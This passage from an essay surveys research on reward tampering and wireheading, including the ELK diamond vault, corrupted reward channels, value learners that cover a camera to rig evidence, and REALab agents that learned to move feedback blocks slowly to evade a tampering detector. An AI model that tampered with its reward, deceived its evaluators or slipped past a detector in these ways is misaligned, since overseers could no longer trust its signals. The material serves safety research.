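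### The diamond in the vault

One could try to train a system to make the translation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this could fail even for very simple questions. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor predicts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

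To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft somehow. The trainers therefore add a reporter, a part of the system that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when people can't tell.

At least two reporters would do equally well in training:

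- The **direct translator** finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

People are right in the simple cases, so both reporters give the same answers there. After an undetectable theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If people make any mistakes in the training answers, the simulator matches those answers better than the translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes. An evaluator that received its descriptions from the simulator would correctly value the world that people would believe exists.

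Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in every case they could imagine, including unlikely ones, and found a counterexample to each proposal they examined closely. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then gives the correct answers. A reporter could pass this test by simulating an observer who checks every trick a person might think of, but it would still miss a theft that used physics unknown to people.

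Another proposal penalises complicated reporters, since the simulator has to model a whole person while the translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor's model, and for a large enough predictor it would be more complicated than the model of the person. Penalising computation time looked more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's calculations. Whether this favours the translator depends on how hard the training questions are for the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues left that open.

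### What models have been made to report

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the obstacle more precise. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. The paper proves that in suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers seems a good way to train honesty.

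Their main theorem shows why this isn't enough. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, a training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well may produce one that predicts the grader's verdict instead of answering honestly. If the grader makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that performs as well as possible will be dishonest in this way. The theorem about mistake-free training doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is. It also assumes that people and the agent use the same variables, so the impossibility result doesn't depend on ghosts or missing atoms.

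A perfect oracle would give the trainers a test that Christiano and colleagues lacked. They could carry out a plan, read the meter, and compare the reading with the value of the world the reporter described. If the described world is worth 0.8 and the meter reads 0.3, the description must be wrong, even if it fooled everyone involved. But a reporter could also pass this test by predicting what the meter's camera will record and describing a world with that value. Friedl and colleagues' theorem therefore applies here too, with the camera's reading as the grader.

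The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the agent, because these can distinguish between agents that behave alike. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the vault report, describes one such approach, which looks for anomalies in how the model reaches its prediction. The aim is to separate cases in which the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases in which it predicts tampering with the cameras.

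Researchers have had some success in extracting knowledge that language models have learned but leave out of their answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They wrote 90 test questions with more than 1,500 true facts as answers, and asked each question ten times. The answers from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, originally included 26 per cent of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, its answers included 73 per cent. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

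Two simpler methods also worked on three much larger censored models, which had started with honesty scores below 30 out of 100. When the researchers asked one of the original models to judge its own answers as if another model had written them, it detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model. No method removed all the falsehoods. Training on ordinary conversations also made the answers more truthful, which suggests that part of the improvement came from weakening the censorship rather than teaching honesty.

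This is a considerable improvement, but the problem was easier than the vault problem because the researchers could check every answer against known facts, which were already stated in ordinary words. The vault's owners need answers that nobody can check, from a model that may not have a variable for "diamond".

### Goals defined by experiments

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) defines goals in a way that applies to every model, so they don't have to be translated from one model to another. The reward depends on a hidden state of the environment, and the agent doesn't receive the reward as a signal.

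Without further conditions, such a goal may be impossible to learn. Suppose an agent has two levers. One always puts the world in a state worth 1 and the other in a state worth 0, but the agent's screen stays blank either way. If the agent thinks each lever is equally likely to be the good one, it can expect only 0.5 per step forever, while an agent that knew the right lever would get 1 at every step after the first.

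Kosoy's explanation is that the two states differ in value but no experiment can distinguish them. Kosoy therefore defines a state by the observations that would follow, with their probabilities, from every possible course of action. States that agree on all of these count as one state. The reward must also meet two conditions:

- It must be **continuous**, so that very small differences in those probabilities, or differences that appear only in the very distant future, change the reward very little.
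- It must be **affine**, so that a state that behaves like a coin toss between two others is worth the average of the two.

Kosoy proves that for every reward of this kind, there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an estimate that equals, on average, the reward when the experiment began. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent can step left, then step right, then look. It sees the right end only if it started there, whether the corridor has four squares or five, so this goal still applies when the model changes.

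The experiment may damage what the agent values. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to see what it has made, but opening the shutter sets the machinery moving and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to look now and then to learn which levers work, and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time.

Kosoy also shows that an agent that cares enough about the distant future can learn to do nearly as well as one that knew its environment from the start. For this to hold, there must be a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to see them, though it need not know what they are worth. The experiments must also have a limited average length, and the agent must be able to recover from any mistake it can make.

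Someone still has to turn an everyday goal into an experiment. "One step from the right end" and "two steps from the left end" refer to the same square in the shorter corridor, but they require different experiments. Kosoy leaves open how to extend a goal from one model to all the others, and sees no reason why de Blanc's map should always produce a valid reward.

The definition also excludes some things people care about. If no experiment could reveal what happened to the vanished friend, the friend's happiness can't affect the reward. If an agent receives the same blank observation after its death whatever happens in the world, it can't prefer one such future to another, so a robot bodyguard would have no reason to die for the person it protects. And if nothing the agent did could expose a painted screen hiding the delta, the painted delta and the real one would be the same state.

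### Is this a problem of value?

Some of the translation looks like part of specifying value. If people value the absence of depression or the happiness of their ancestors, then specifying their values includes specifying what those words refer to. Prediction alone can't settle what they refer to, because the people who lose their belief in ghosts have to decide which of their values to keep, and two groups with the same beliefs about the world could reasonably decide differently. Demski therefore wants an AI to use models that people would judge better at tracking what they care about, and that judgement is partly about values.

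The case for calling it a problem of connecting the agent to the world is that the difficulty remains even when the question has nothing to do with value. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only plain facts, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Their human simulator would be just as much of a problem for someone who wanted to destroy the diamond. Friedl and colleagues' theorem also applies to questions about sunshine or computer code. Wentworth, whose argument starts from human values, also says that the conceptual difficulty is in the pointers, not the values.

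The right answer depends on the language the evaluator accepts. If it accepts ordinary words, the agent has to decide whether a new kind of wetland counts as "healthy", and the answer may depend on what makes a wetland good. If it accepts only physical descriptions, the evaluator makes all such decisions, leaving only the factual question of what the agent's variables stand for. A hypothetical evaluator could read the agent's model directly and need no description, but it would have to work out what the numbers inside a particular machine refer to, as well as how good each possible world is.

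## What if the agent treats the oracle's readings as evidence about value?

An agent that has only a meter could use the readings as evidence about what makes a world good, then apply what it learns to worlds that don't exist yet. It wouldn't have to describe those worlds to the meter.

### An agent that is unsure what is valuable

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey proposed an agent of this kind, a value learner. It has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability, depending on what the agent has done and perceived. It chooses its next action like this:

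*y*ₖ = argmax Σ [ Σ *U*(*yx*≤ₘ) × *P*(*U* | *yx*≤ₘ) ] × *P*(*yx*≤ₘ | *yx*<ₖ *y*ₖ)

The outer sum runs over every way the record could continue, as it does for an observation-utility agent. The inner sum replaces that agent's single utility function with a weighted average of the functions in the pool. Each function's weight is its probability given the complete future record, including evidence the agent has yet to receive.

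The essay *Value learners & wireheading* uses a delivery drone to explain why the weights have to come from the future record. The drone is carrying a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work, and it can ask which. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and asking subtracts 0.05. If the drone judged every outcome with its present weights, delivering to either address would be worth 0.5 whatever it learned, so asking would only lower the total by 0.05. If it instead judges outcomes with the weights it will have after asking, it expects 0.95 from asking first.

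Scoring the future with future values led the hedonistic chess player to type the command that made it permanently satisfied. The value learner also scores the future this way, but its designers fix in advance the rule that turns a record into probabilities. The agent's actions affect which record comes about, but not what a given record implies. The rule also contains no bonus for a high reading or a confident belief. If the agent considered overwriting the memory that holds its probabilities, it would score that plan with the original rule, under which the overwriting is one more event in the record.

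A further protection applies if the agent uses the same probabilities to predict evidence and to learn from it. It can then expect an experiment to teach it something, but not to make it more confident in the utility function it would find easiest to satisfy. Suppose it gives that function a probability of 30 per cent. An experiment might raise this to 60 per cent or lower it to zero, but if the two results are equally likely, the average is still 30 per cent.

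### Covering the camera during a trial

Suppose the agent is again considering a dam. It can predict how much power the dam will supply and how much of the delta will wash away, but it doesn't know how much each matters. It thinks two utility functions are equally likely. The world with the dam is worth 0.8 if power matters more and 0.3 if the delta matters more. Both functions assign 0.61 to the present world, which is what the box shows.

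The agent can first build a small trial dam on a side channel. The box will then display 0.62 if power matters more and 0.60 if the delta does. The agent could also hold a sheet of paper marked 0.62 in front of the camera during the trial.

What the agent learns depends on its likelihood, the probability it gives each reading under each utility function. If the likelihood accounts for the paper, the camera is certain to read 0.62 under both functions, so the reading leaves the odds even. If the likelihood ignores the paper, a reading of 0.62 is possible only under the first function, so the agent becomes certain that power matters more.

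| Plan (ignoring the cost of the trial) | Value if the likelihood accounts for the paper | Value if it ignores the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the river alone | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Build the dam without a trial | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Run the trial with a clear camera | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Run the trial with the paper | 0.61 | 0.8 |

With a clear camera, the agent builds the dam half the time, for a value of 0.8, and otherwise leaves the river alone, for a value of 0.61. Covering the camera would lower the first agent's expected value by 0.095, so it has a reason to keep the lens clean. The second agent uses the paper, concludes that power matters more and builds the dam, although the dam's expected value is actually 0.55.

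The second agent correctly predicts what the camera will read, but draws the wrong conclusion from that reading because it ignores the paper. It can exploit this mismatch to obtain evidence for a more convenient utility function, even though it doesn't want a high number for its own sake. If its predictions also ignored the paper, it would have no reason to hold the paper up, though anyone else could still mislead it that way.

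### When the agent can't tell which readings are false

The agent in this example put up the paper itself, so it could easily know that the reading was false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that don't know where their readings go wrong. Its model has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, a true reward for each state, and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the reward the agent receives. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into a 1, while in the kitchen it might leave the reward unchanged.

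A perfect oracle fixes the true reward, but it doesn't restrict the corruption function.

The researchers measured performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knew the true rewards and the corruption from the start. Their theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. They proved that, for any starting state and length of time, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have.

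The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. If a healthy delta is worth 0.9 in one world, it is worth 0.1 in the mirror world, where the corruption function turns the 0.1 into a reading of 0.9. The agent receives the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so if it earns 70 in one, it earns 30 in the other. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because nothing the agent observes distinguishes the two worlds.

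Because not all kinds of corruption are equally possible, Everitt and colleagues also studied a much easier problem. The agent could go to any state and stay there, most states had fairly high rewards, and at most a few states were corrupt. Even so, they found a class of such worlds in which an agent that used rewards only as evidence about the true reward did as badly as a reward maximiser. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent could end up losing 0.99 of a possible 1 per step.

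In these worlds, the agent that treats reward as evidence knows that some readings may be false but cannot tell which. It eventually settles on the state whose reading looks best to it, and that state may be corrupt. So treating readings as evidence removes the motive for corrupting them, but the agent can still misinterpret them.

### Learning about one state from another

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the robot's sensor fails in the shower, every reading it gets of the shower's reward comes from the faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. The robot could stand in the kitchen and ask someone whether it is good for a robot to spend all day in the shower.

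Suppose there are two states, each worth either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that readings are false in at most one of them. In both states, it gets readings of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If either value were wrong, readings would be false in both states, which the agent knows is impossible, so it can be certain of both values. An ordinary reinforcement learner would get a reading of each state's value only in that state, so three of the four combinations of values would remain possible.

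The general theorem assumes that at most *q* states are corrupt and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if, for every state, it can get reports of that state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote, since at most *q* of the reports can be wrong. Under the same conditions, the average regret per step of the agent that treats rewards as evidence falls to zero.

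The magic box does not provide decoupled feedback by itself, because it reports only on the present world. While the camera is covered, the agent can't see what the box displays, and after the agent removes the paper, the box reports on a different world. A printed log would help, because the agent could uncover the camera, read what the box displayed an hour ago and compare that with what the agent saw at the time. An evaluator would be better still, because the agent could ask about a world with a covered camera before covering the camera. Neither helps if the agent has also altered the log or the line to the evaluator, since the theorem depends on a limit to how many sources are false.

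### Forbidding actions that would rig the evidence

Designers may not be able to write a likelihood that accounts for every piece of paper, smudge or loose cable that could distort a reading. Everitt and Hutter looked for a way around this in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent uses rewards to learn a utility function. It has one set of probabilities for the reward it will receive in each state, and another for the state's true value, based on a pool of candidate utility functions.

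Without any restriction, this agent makes the same choices as a reward maximiser. In one example, a chess program considers two possible utility functions. The first, which has probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss. The second assigns +1 to a loss, and both assign 0 to a neutral position. The program can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. That report would make it certain that the second function is correct, under which losing is worth 1, so it chooses to lose.

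Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if the two sets of probabilities agree in every state the action might lead to. The chess program assigns probability 1 to its altered sensor reporting 1, but its pool gives only a 1/3 chance that a loss is worth 1, so the rule forbids this alteration. With the unaltered sensor, the program values a loss at (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1), or −1/3, and ranks the neutral position higher.

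The same test would forbid the paper during the trial at the dam, without anyone having to list paper as a forbidden object. With the paper in place, the agent is certain it will read 0.62, but its utility functions give that value a probability of one half. With a clear camera, both probabilities are one half.

Everitt and Hutter proved that under this restriction, the value of an action is the average utility of its outcome, weighted by the agent's present probabilities. The agent gains nothing from steering its beliefs towards a more convenient utility function, but it can still learn from what it observes. In their example, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

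The proof assumes that the two sets of probabilities already agree wherever the reward is genuine, and that the agent has at least one permitted action. The agent can learn the correct function only if false rewards also come solely from its own deliberate actions, a condition that a smudged lens would violate. The model covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences as an open question.

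They also tried the idea in a toy world with 20 states, ten possible utility functions and three ways of distorting the reward. The reward maximiser always chose the distortion that gave the highest reported reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent had only honest states to choose from. This agent had worked out suitable probabilities for the utility functions from two states that its designers knew to be honest. The designer of a more complicated system would also have to find such states.

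### Blocks that store the feedback

Most simulated environments deliver rewards to the agent through a channel it can't touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a three-dimensional world without such a channel. A program stores each number as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent learns from the number it reads off them. Pushing one block makes the next reading wrong, while pushing the other makes all later readings wrong.

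Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this world to test a form of decoupled feedback in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, their agent independently picks two actions from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor considers the long-term consequences of the action it was asked about when giving approval, and the agent adjusts its policy only for that action.

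Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but a push adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads. An agent that always asks about the action it takes reads 1 for working and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. If the decoupled agent pushes half the time, its average score is 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about pushing. Pushing raises both averages by 5, so the agent still learns that working is better. Uesato and colleagues proved that corruption doesn't change the expected adjustment, provided that the corruption adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about.

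In the main task, the agents collected small apples worth 1 each, then unlocked a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored number ever differed from the true one by more than 10. Each result is an average over two training runs, measured over 5,000 episodes. The researchers tested two versions of the approval agents, which used different learning algorithms.

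| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learner from approval of the action it takes | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Learner from decoupled approval | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| Learner with secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6 per cent probably reflects accidental collisions with the blocks. The better decoupled agent tampered no more often than that. However, most of the improvement over the standard agent came from learning from approval without looking ahead to later feedback, which left the agent no reason to seek out the blocks. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

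The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. It moved both blocks a little at a time instead of shoving one, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Before training, the detector had caught all the tampering by a standard agent.

These agents did not infer utility functions, so the experiment tested decoupled feedback rather than Dewey's value learner. The supervisor was close to a perfect evaluator of actions, because its approval came from a network that the researchers had trained with secure access to the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. An action could raise the score only for questions about itself, for example if an agent persuaded its supervisor that persuasion is good.

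### Learning from people who know the goal

Another approach removes the reward signal altogether. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the function that determines it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and revises these probabilities by watching what the person does. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming either aim separately.

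The robot needs a likelihood here too, to connect the person's actions with what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that this likelihood depends on the person's whole policy, not just on the action the robot sees. A cook may take one lemon because they want a lemon, or to teach the robot that the dish needs more, so the robot has to know whether the cook is teaching it.

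Some researchers have argued that robots in assistance games are safe from corrupted signals because they use what they see only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample. In an everyday version of it, a robot and a person can be in a garden or a shed. Whenever they are in the shed, the robot sees the person signal that they want to stay, but half the time they end up in the garden anyway. Two explanations predict everything the robot sees. The person may want to stay but often fail, or they may be signalling to leave and succeeding half the time, while the poor light in the shed makes the robot misread the signal. If the robot considers misreading less likely, it will keep them in the shed forever, even if the person wants the garden.

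This example is more contrived than a shower short-circuiting a reward sensor, and the researchers accept that assistance-game robots may be less vulnerable than reward maximisers. The robot also had no other information about the shed, though a conversation in the garden could have settled the question.

Putting a person between the robot and the magic box doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the person watches the box and tries to raise its reading, while the robot watches the person and never sees the reading itself. The robot would have to allow for the person misreading the display or choosing a poor way to raise the number.

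#### Changing the people

A robot might also change the people it learns from. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. The assistant hasn't misread the user or interfered with the rating form. This is close to the hard problem of wireheading, in which an agent changes the thing its goal refers to.

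The original assistance game leaves out this possibility by assuming that the person's reward function never changes. A robot that relied on this assumption could mistake preferences it had created for ones the person had all along. A designer could instead define the goal as whatever the person wants at the end, but then the robot would gain by making them want something easy to provide. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote people's brains.

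A value learner with the magic box passes this test more easily because, as with the drug, changing what people want doesn't change which utility function is correct. The agent could still misread the box.

### Agents that avoid asking

People cannot give an agent such a fixed source, so some designs let it learn its values from whatever answers it receives. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how easily such an agent comes to manipulate how it is taught. His example is an agent that thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right.

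If the agent judges its later actions by the values it will have when it takes them, asking is worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3), or 2. Acting without asking is worth 1.5, because the agent would cause three deaths and give each a weight of one half, so it asks. But if it judges its later actions by its present values, as the simple version of the drone does, asking is worth only 1, and it doesn't ask.

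Now suppose the agent uses its later values but already knows that the programmers will answer "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because the agent would bake one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values remain evenly split until it hears the answer. So the agent doesn't ask, and it kills three people.

Armstrong's remedy, conservation of expected ethics, requires that no action change the probability the agent expects, on average, to give a utility function later. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" should already value only cakes. He found that this isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of the easier item but only one of the harder, and doesn't yet know which is which. A reliable source is about to tell it that the harder item is the right choice. The news would leave the probability of "cake" at one half but lower the agent's expected utility from 1.5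 to 1, so the agent would avoid hearing it. The average also has to stay the same given any fact the agent might learn, such as that cakes are easy to make.

Armstrong also proposed a less elegant design that compensates the agent for each approved change of values. When its utility function changes, the agent receives a constant that exactly cancels the expected gain or loss, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But before the change, the agent would sacrifice anything it will value afterwards for a tiny gain according to its present values.

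#### Rigged and unrigged learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) tests this kind of behaviour in a small grid. An agent must find out whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching a pile of money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The agent can ask its father, who is nearby, or its mother, who is further away. The first answer settles its career. If it asks nobody, it gives each career a weight of one half.

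The researchers compared this agent with a counterfactual agent, for which the correct career is whatever its mother would say if it went straight to her. They judged both agents by the mother's answer.

| What the agent knows beforehand | Behaviour of the standard agent | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Walks to its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
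| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing about either answer | Asks its father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent makes a pointless trip because only an actual answer can change its career. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change the reward function it expects to learn. They proved that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the rewards makes the agent choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another by every reward function it might learn, just to influence which one it learns.

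An unriggable process can still go wrong. Before a chess game, a coin toss decides which colour the agent will play, and the agent is to be rewarded for winning with that colour. The agent can reverse the reward without changing its colour, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

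The stronger condition that the process be uninfluenceable rules this out. The correct reward function must depend only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions don't determine, so that evidence only helps the agent discover those facts. If both parents are certain to agree, asking either one meets this condition.

The true value of the world is also such a fact. An agent that uses the box's readings to learn which utility function is correct can therefore have an uninfluenceable learning process, as long as its likelihood accounts for the camera. If its designers instead define the correct function as the one that best fits whatever the camera records, the learning process becomes riggable, even though the box is just as accurate.

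### Two ways to keep the source fixed

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare two uninfluenceable designs. In the first, called direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward function the user intends and treats everything the user provides as evidence about that function. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, this agent goes straight to the user if it knows the user is trustworthy. It doesn't learn from sources it knows are unreliable.

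They found that this agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. The result requires much the same conditions as their other designs, applied to the evidence instead of the reward function. Even then, the agent might interrogate the user by force to get better evidence.

The second design is a counterfactual reward function. The agent tries to predict which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and waiting there. If it predicts that the user would have told it to collect diamonds, it collects diamonds. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent that has to follow whatever instructions are in the envelope in an hour can write them itself. But forging a letter doesn't help the agent learn what the instructions would have been had nobody switched it on, if those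 are the ones it has to follow.

The agent can't score its actions by the magic box's readings from a world where nobody switched the agent on, because those readings don't show whether the agent's dam did any good. But the agent could ask which utility function a year of those readings would have supported, then use that function to judge its plans.

Each design can also lead an agent to ignore people when they are right. A direct learner with a poor likelihood function may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed the harmless policy, for instance because the mistake was discovered only later.

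### Is the likelihood a specification of value?

Mathematically, Dewey's inner sum is itself a utility function, because it takes a complete record and returns one number. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point about any agent that changes its utility function according to its history. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* similarly treats a method of learning rewards as the rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each history.

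The dam trial shows how much can depend on this rule. In one record, the agent covers the camera, reads 0.62 and builds the dam. An agent with one likelihood values that record at 0.55, while an agent with the other values it at 0.8. Both agents have the same two utility functions, starting probabilities and perfect box, but they pursue different goals because they interpret the reading differently.

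An agent also can't learn the right likelihood from its rewards. Everitt and colleagues note that a direct learner never observes the true reward, so it can't compare the evidence with it, and its designers have to specify how the two are related. For the same reason, the agent couldn't tell from a year of accurate readings whether the distal or the proximal hypothesis was correct.

With a perfect oracle, though, very little of what the designers supply is about what is good. They have to tell the agent that the number on the display is always the true value, and identify the display in the agent's model of the world. The rest is about paper, lenses and cables, and the agent can learn most of that by pointing its camera at objects whose appearance it can check in other ways. The designers also need a pool of candidate utility functions that includes the right one, but they needn't know which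 one it is. If the right one were missing, accurate readings would eventually contradict every function in the pool.

Without the oracle, the likelihood has to include many more assumptions about value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested deriving it from the assumption that people usually choose what serves their goals, with some random mistakes. Suppose a family builds a house on a flood plain. They may care more about the view than about the risk, or they may have misjudged the risk. Assuming the choice was sensible makes the first explanation more probable, while allowing for wishful thinking favours the second. The choice alone can't show which explanation is right, so a designer who picks a likelihood partly decides what the family wants.

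## Does a system trained on a perfect signal come to want what the signal measures?

The agents discussed so far follow decision rules that their designers wrote, but a trained system pursues whatever goals its training produced. Suppose the magic box supplies the reward and nobody ever tampers with the camera, so that every number used in training is the true value of the world. The trained system might care about the world, about the number, or about something else that was correlated with both during training.

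### How reward acts during training

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable parameters. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

Suppose a network has to choose between a dam with a fish pass and a dam without one. A single parameter θ sets the probability *p* of choosing the fish pass, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The box shows 0.8 after the dam with the fish pass and 0.3 after the other. A common algorithm changes the parameter, on average, by

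Δθ = η × *p*(1 − *p*) × (0.8 − 0.3),

where η is the size of the step. If θ starts at 0, the network chooses the fish pass half the time. With η = 4, one update raises θ to 0.5 and *p* to 62 per cent, and another raises *p* to about 73 per cent.

The rewards appear in this formula, but the network never receives them as input and doesn't have to represent them. If the trainers disconnected the box after training, the network would choose actions as before. AIXI, by contrast, calculates expected reward every time it acts.

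The formula also leaves out the reason for the choice. The network might choose the fish pass because it predicts a healthier river, because it predicts a higher reading, or because that design comes first in its list of options. The reward is 0.8 in each case, and the update strengthens whichever calculation led to the choice.

### Turner's case against reward as a goal

In 2022 Alex Turner concluded from this that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. He wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, if trainers reward a robot for picking up litter, they strengthen the parts of its network that recognise litter, look for it and put it away. Turner doesn't expect agents trained by deep reinforcement learning to value reward intrinsically and above all else. He also objects to treating reward as a utility function, because reward's role in training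 is to change the network, not to express how good an outcome is.

Turner's explanation depends on timing. Suppose a distant button controls the reward. If the agent doesn't press it early in training, the rewards strengthen other habits and aims. By the time the agent is clever enough to understand the button, it already wants other things and has no particular wish to press it. One defender of this view compares the agent to a monk who knows a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change what he wants.

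If Turner is right, an agent trained with the magic box might learn to prevent floods and restore deltas without any theory of reward affecting its plans. But it might still interfere with the camera. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, thinks an AI would probably want to control a reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values.

A commenter on Turner's essay described a possible test. An agent does a simple task in one part of a grid, and later an automatic system sets some buttons in another part. The pattern of the buttons determines the reward, which matches the agent's performance 99 per cent of the time and is random otherwise. The commenter expected an ordinary agent to learn the task and leave the buttons alone if pressing them at random usually brought a very bad reward. The commenter expected more of the agents that plan with a learned model of their world to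 press the buttons, and expected agents designed to explore difficult games to be better still at working out how to use them.

Turner found these predictions plausible, so the disagreement is narrower than his slogan suggests. Much of it is about which kinds of agent explore and plan well enough to find the buttons. He told the commenter that his arguments also covered agents that plan using predictions of reward. But he later wrote that he should have said from the start that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly, as in the example of the two dams. Critics reply that any very capable agent will plan with a model at least some of the time.

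### Cohen's reply

In his reply, Cohen returns to his example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. Objectors told him that the agent could start with a guess about what counts as success and revise it, as people do. Cohen answered that if reward measures success, asking what causes success amounts to asking what causes reward. He argues that once an agent has found that this strategy works in new games, it should consider using it elsewhere and will find that it works there too.

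He also thinks that an agent is deliberately optimising reward if it learns from reward what success is and then pursues success, whether it does so because it enjoys games, because it is competitive, or for any other reason.

This explains well how the agent plays a new game. But the value learner with the trial dam also ran experiments to learn what its readings meant, and it kept the lens clean because it wanted informative readings rather than high ones. An agent can therefore use reward to learn what success is without wanting reward itself. The two aims lead to the same behaviour until the agent can get a reward without succeeding. Training would favour pursuing reward over pursuing success only if the agent had such opportunities during training, or if reward-seeking were easier to learn for some other reason.

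The example also combines two different signals. A game displays its score on the screen, so the agent receives the score as input and can pursue it. The reward that changes the network's parameters may never appear in the input. An agent could become very good at pursuing displayed scores without caring about the reward used to train it.

People learn partly from reward signals in the brain, and Turner points out that they mostly don't pursue those signals for their own sake. Cohen objects that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Many remember being attracted to others before any experience could have rewarded the attraction, so he thinks some human aims must be innate. A critic replies that Turner's side already allows for reward circuits fixed by genes and learning by prediction. Since the two sides disagree about how much of human motivation comes from reward, the comparison with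 people does little to settle what a trained network would want.

### A goal that is neither the good nor the number

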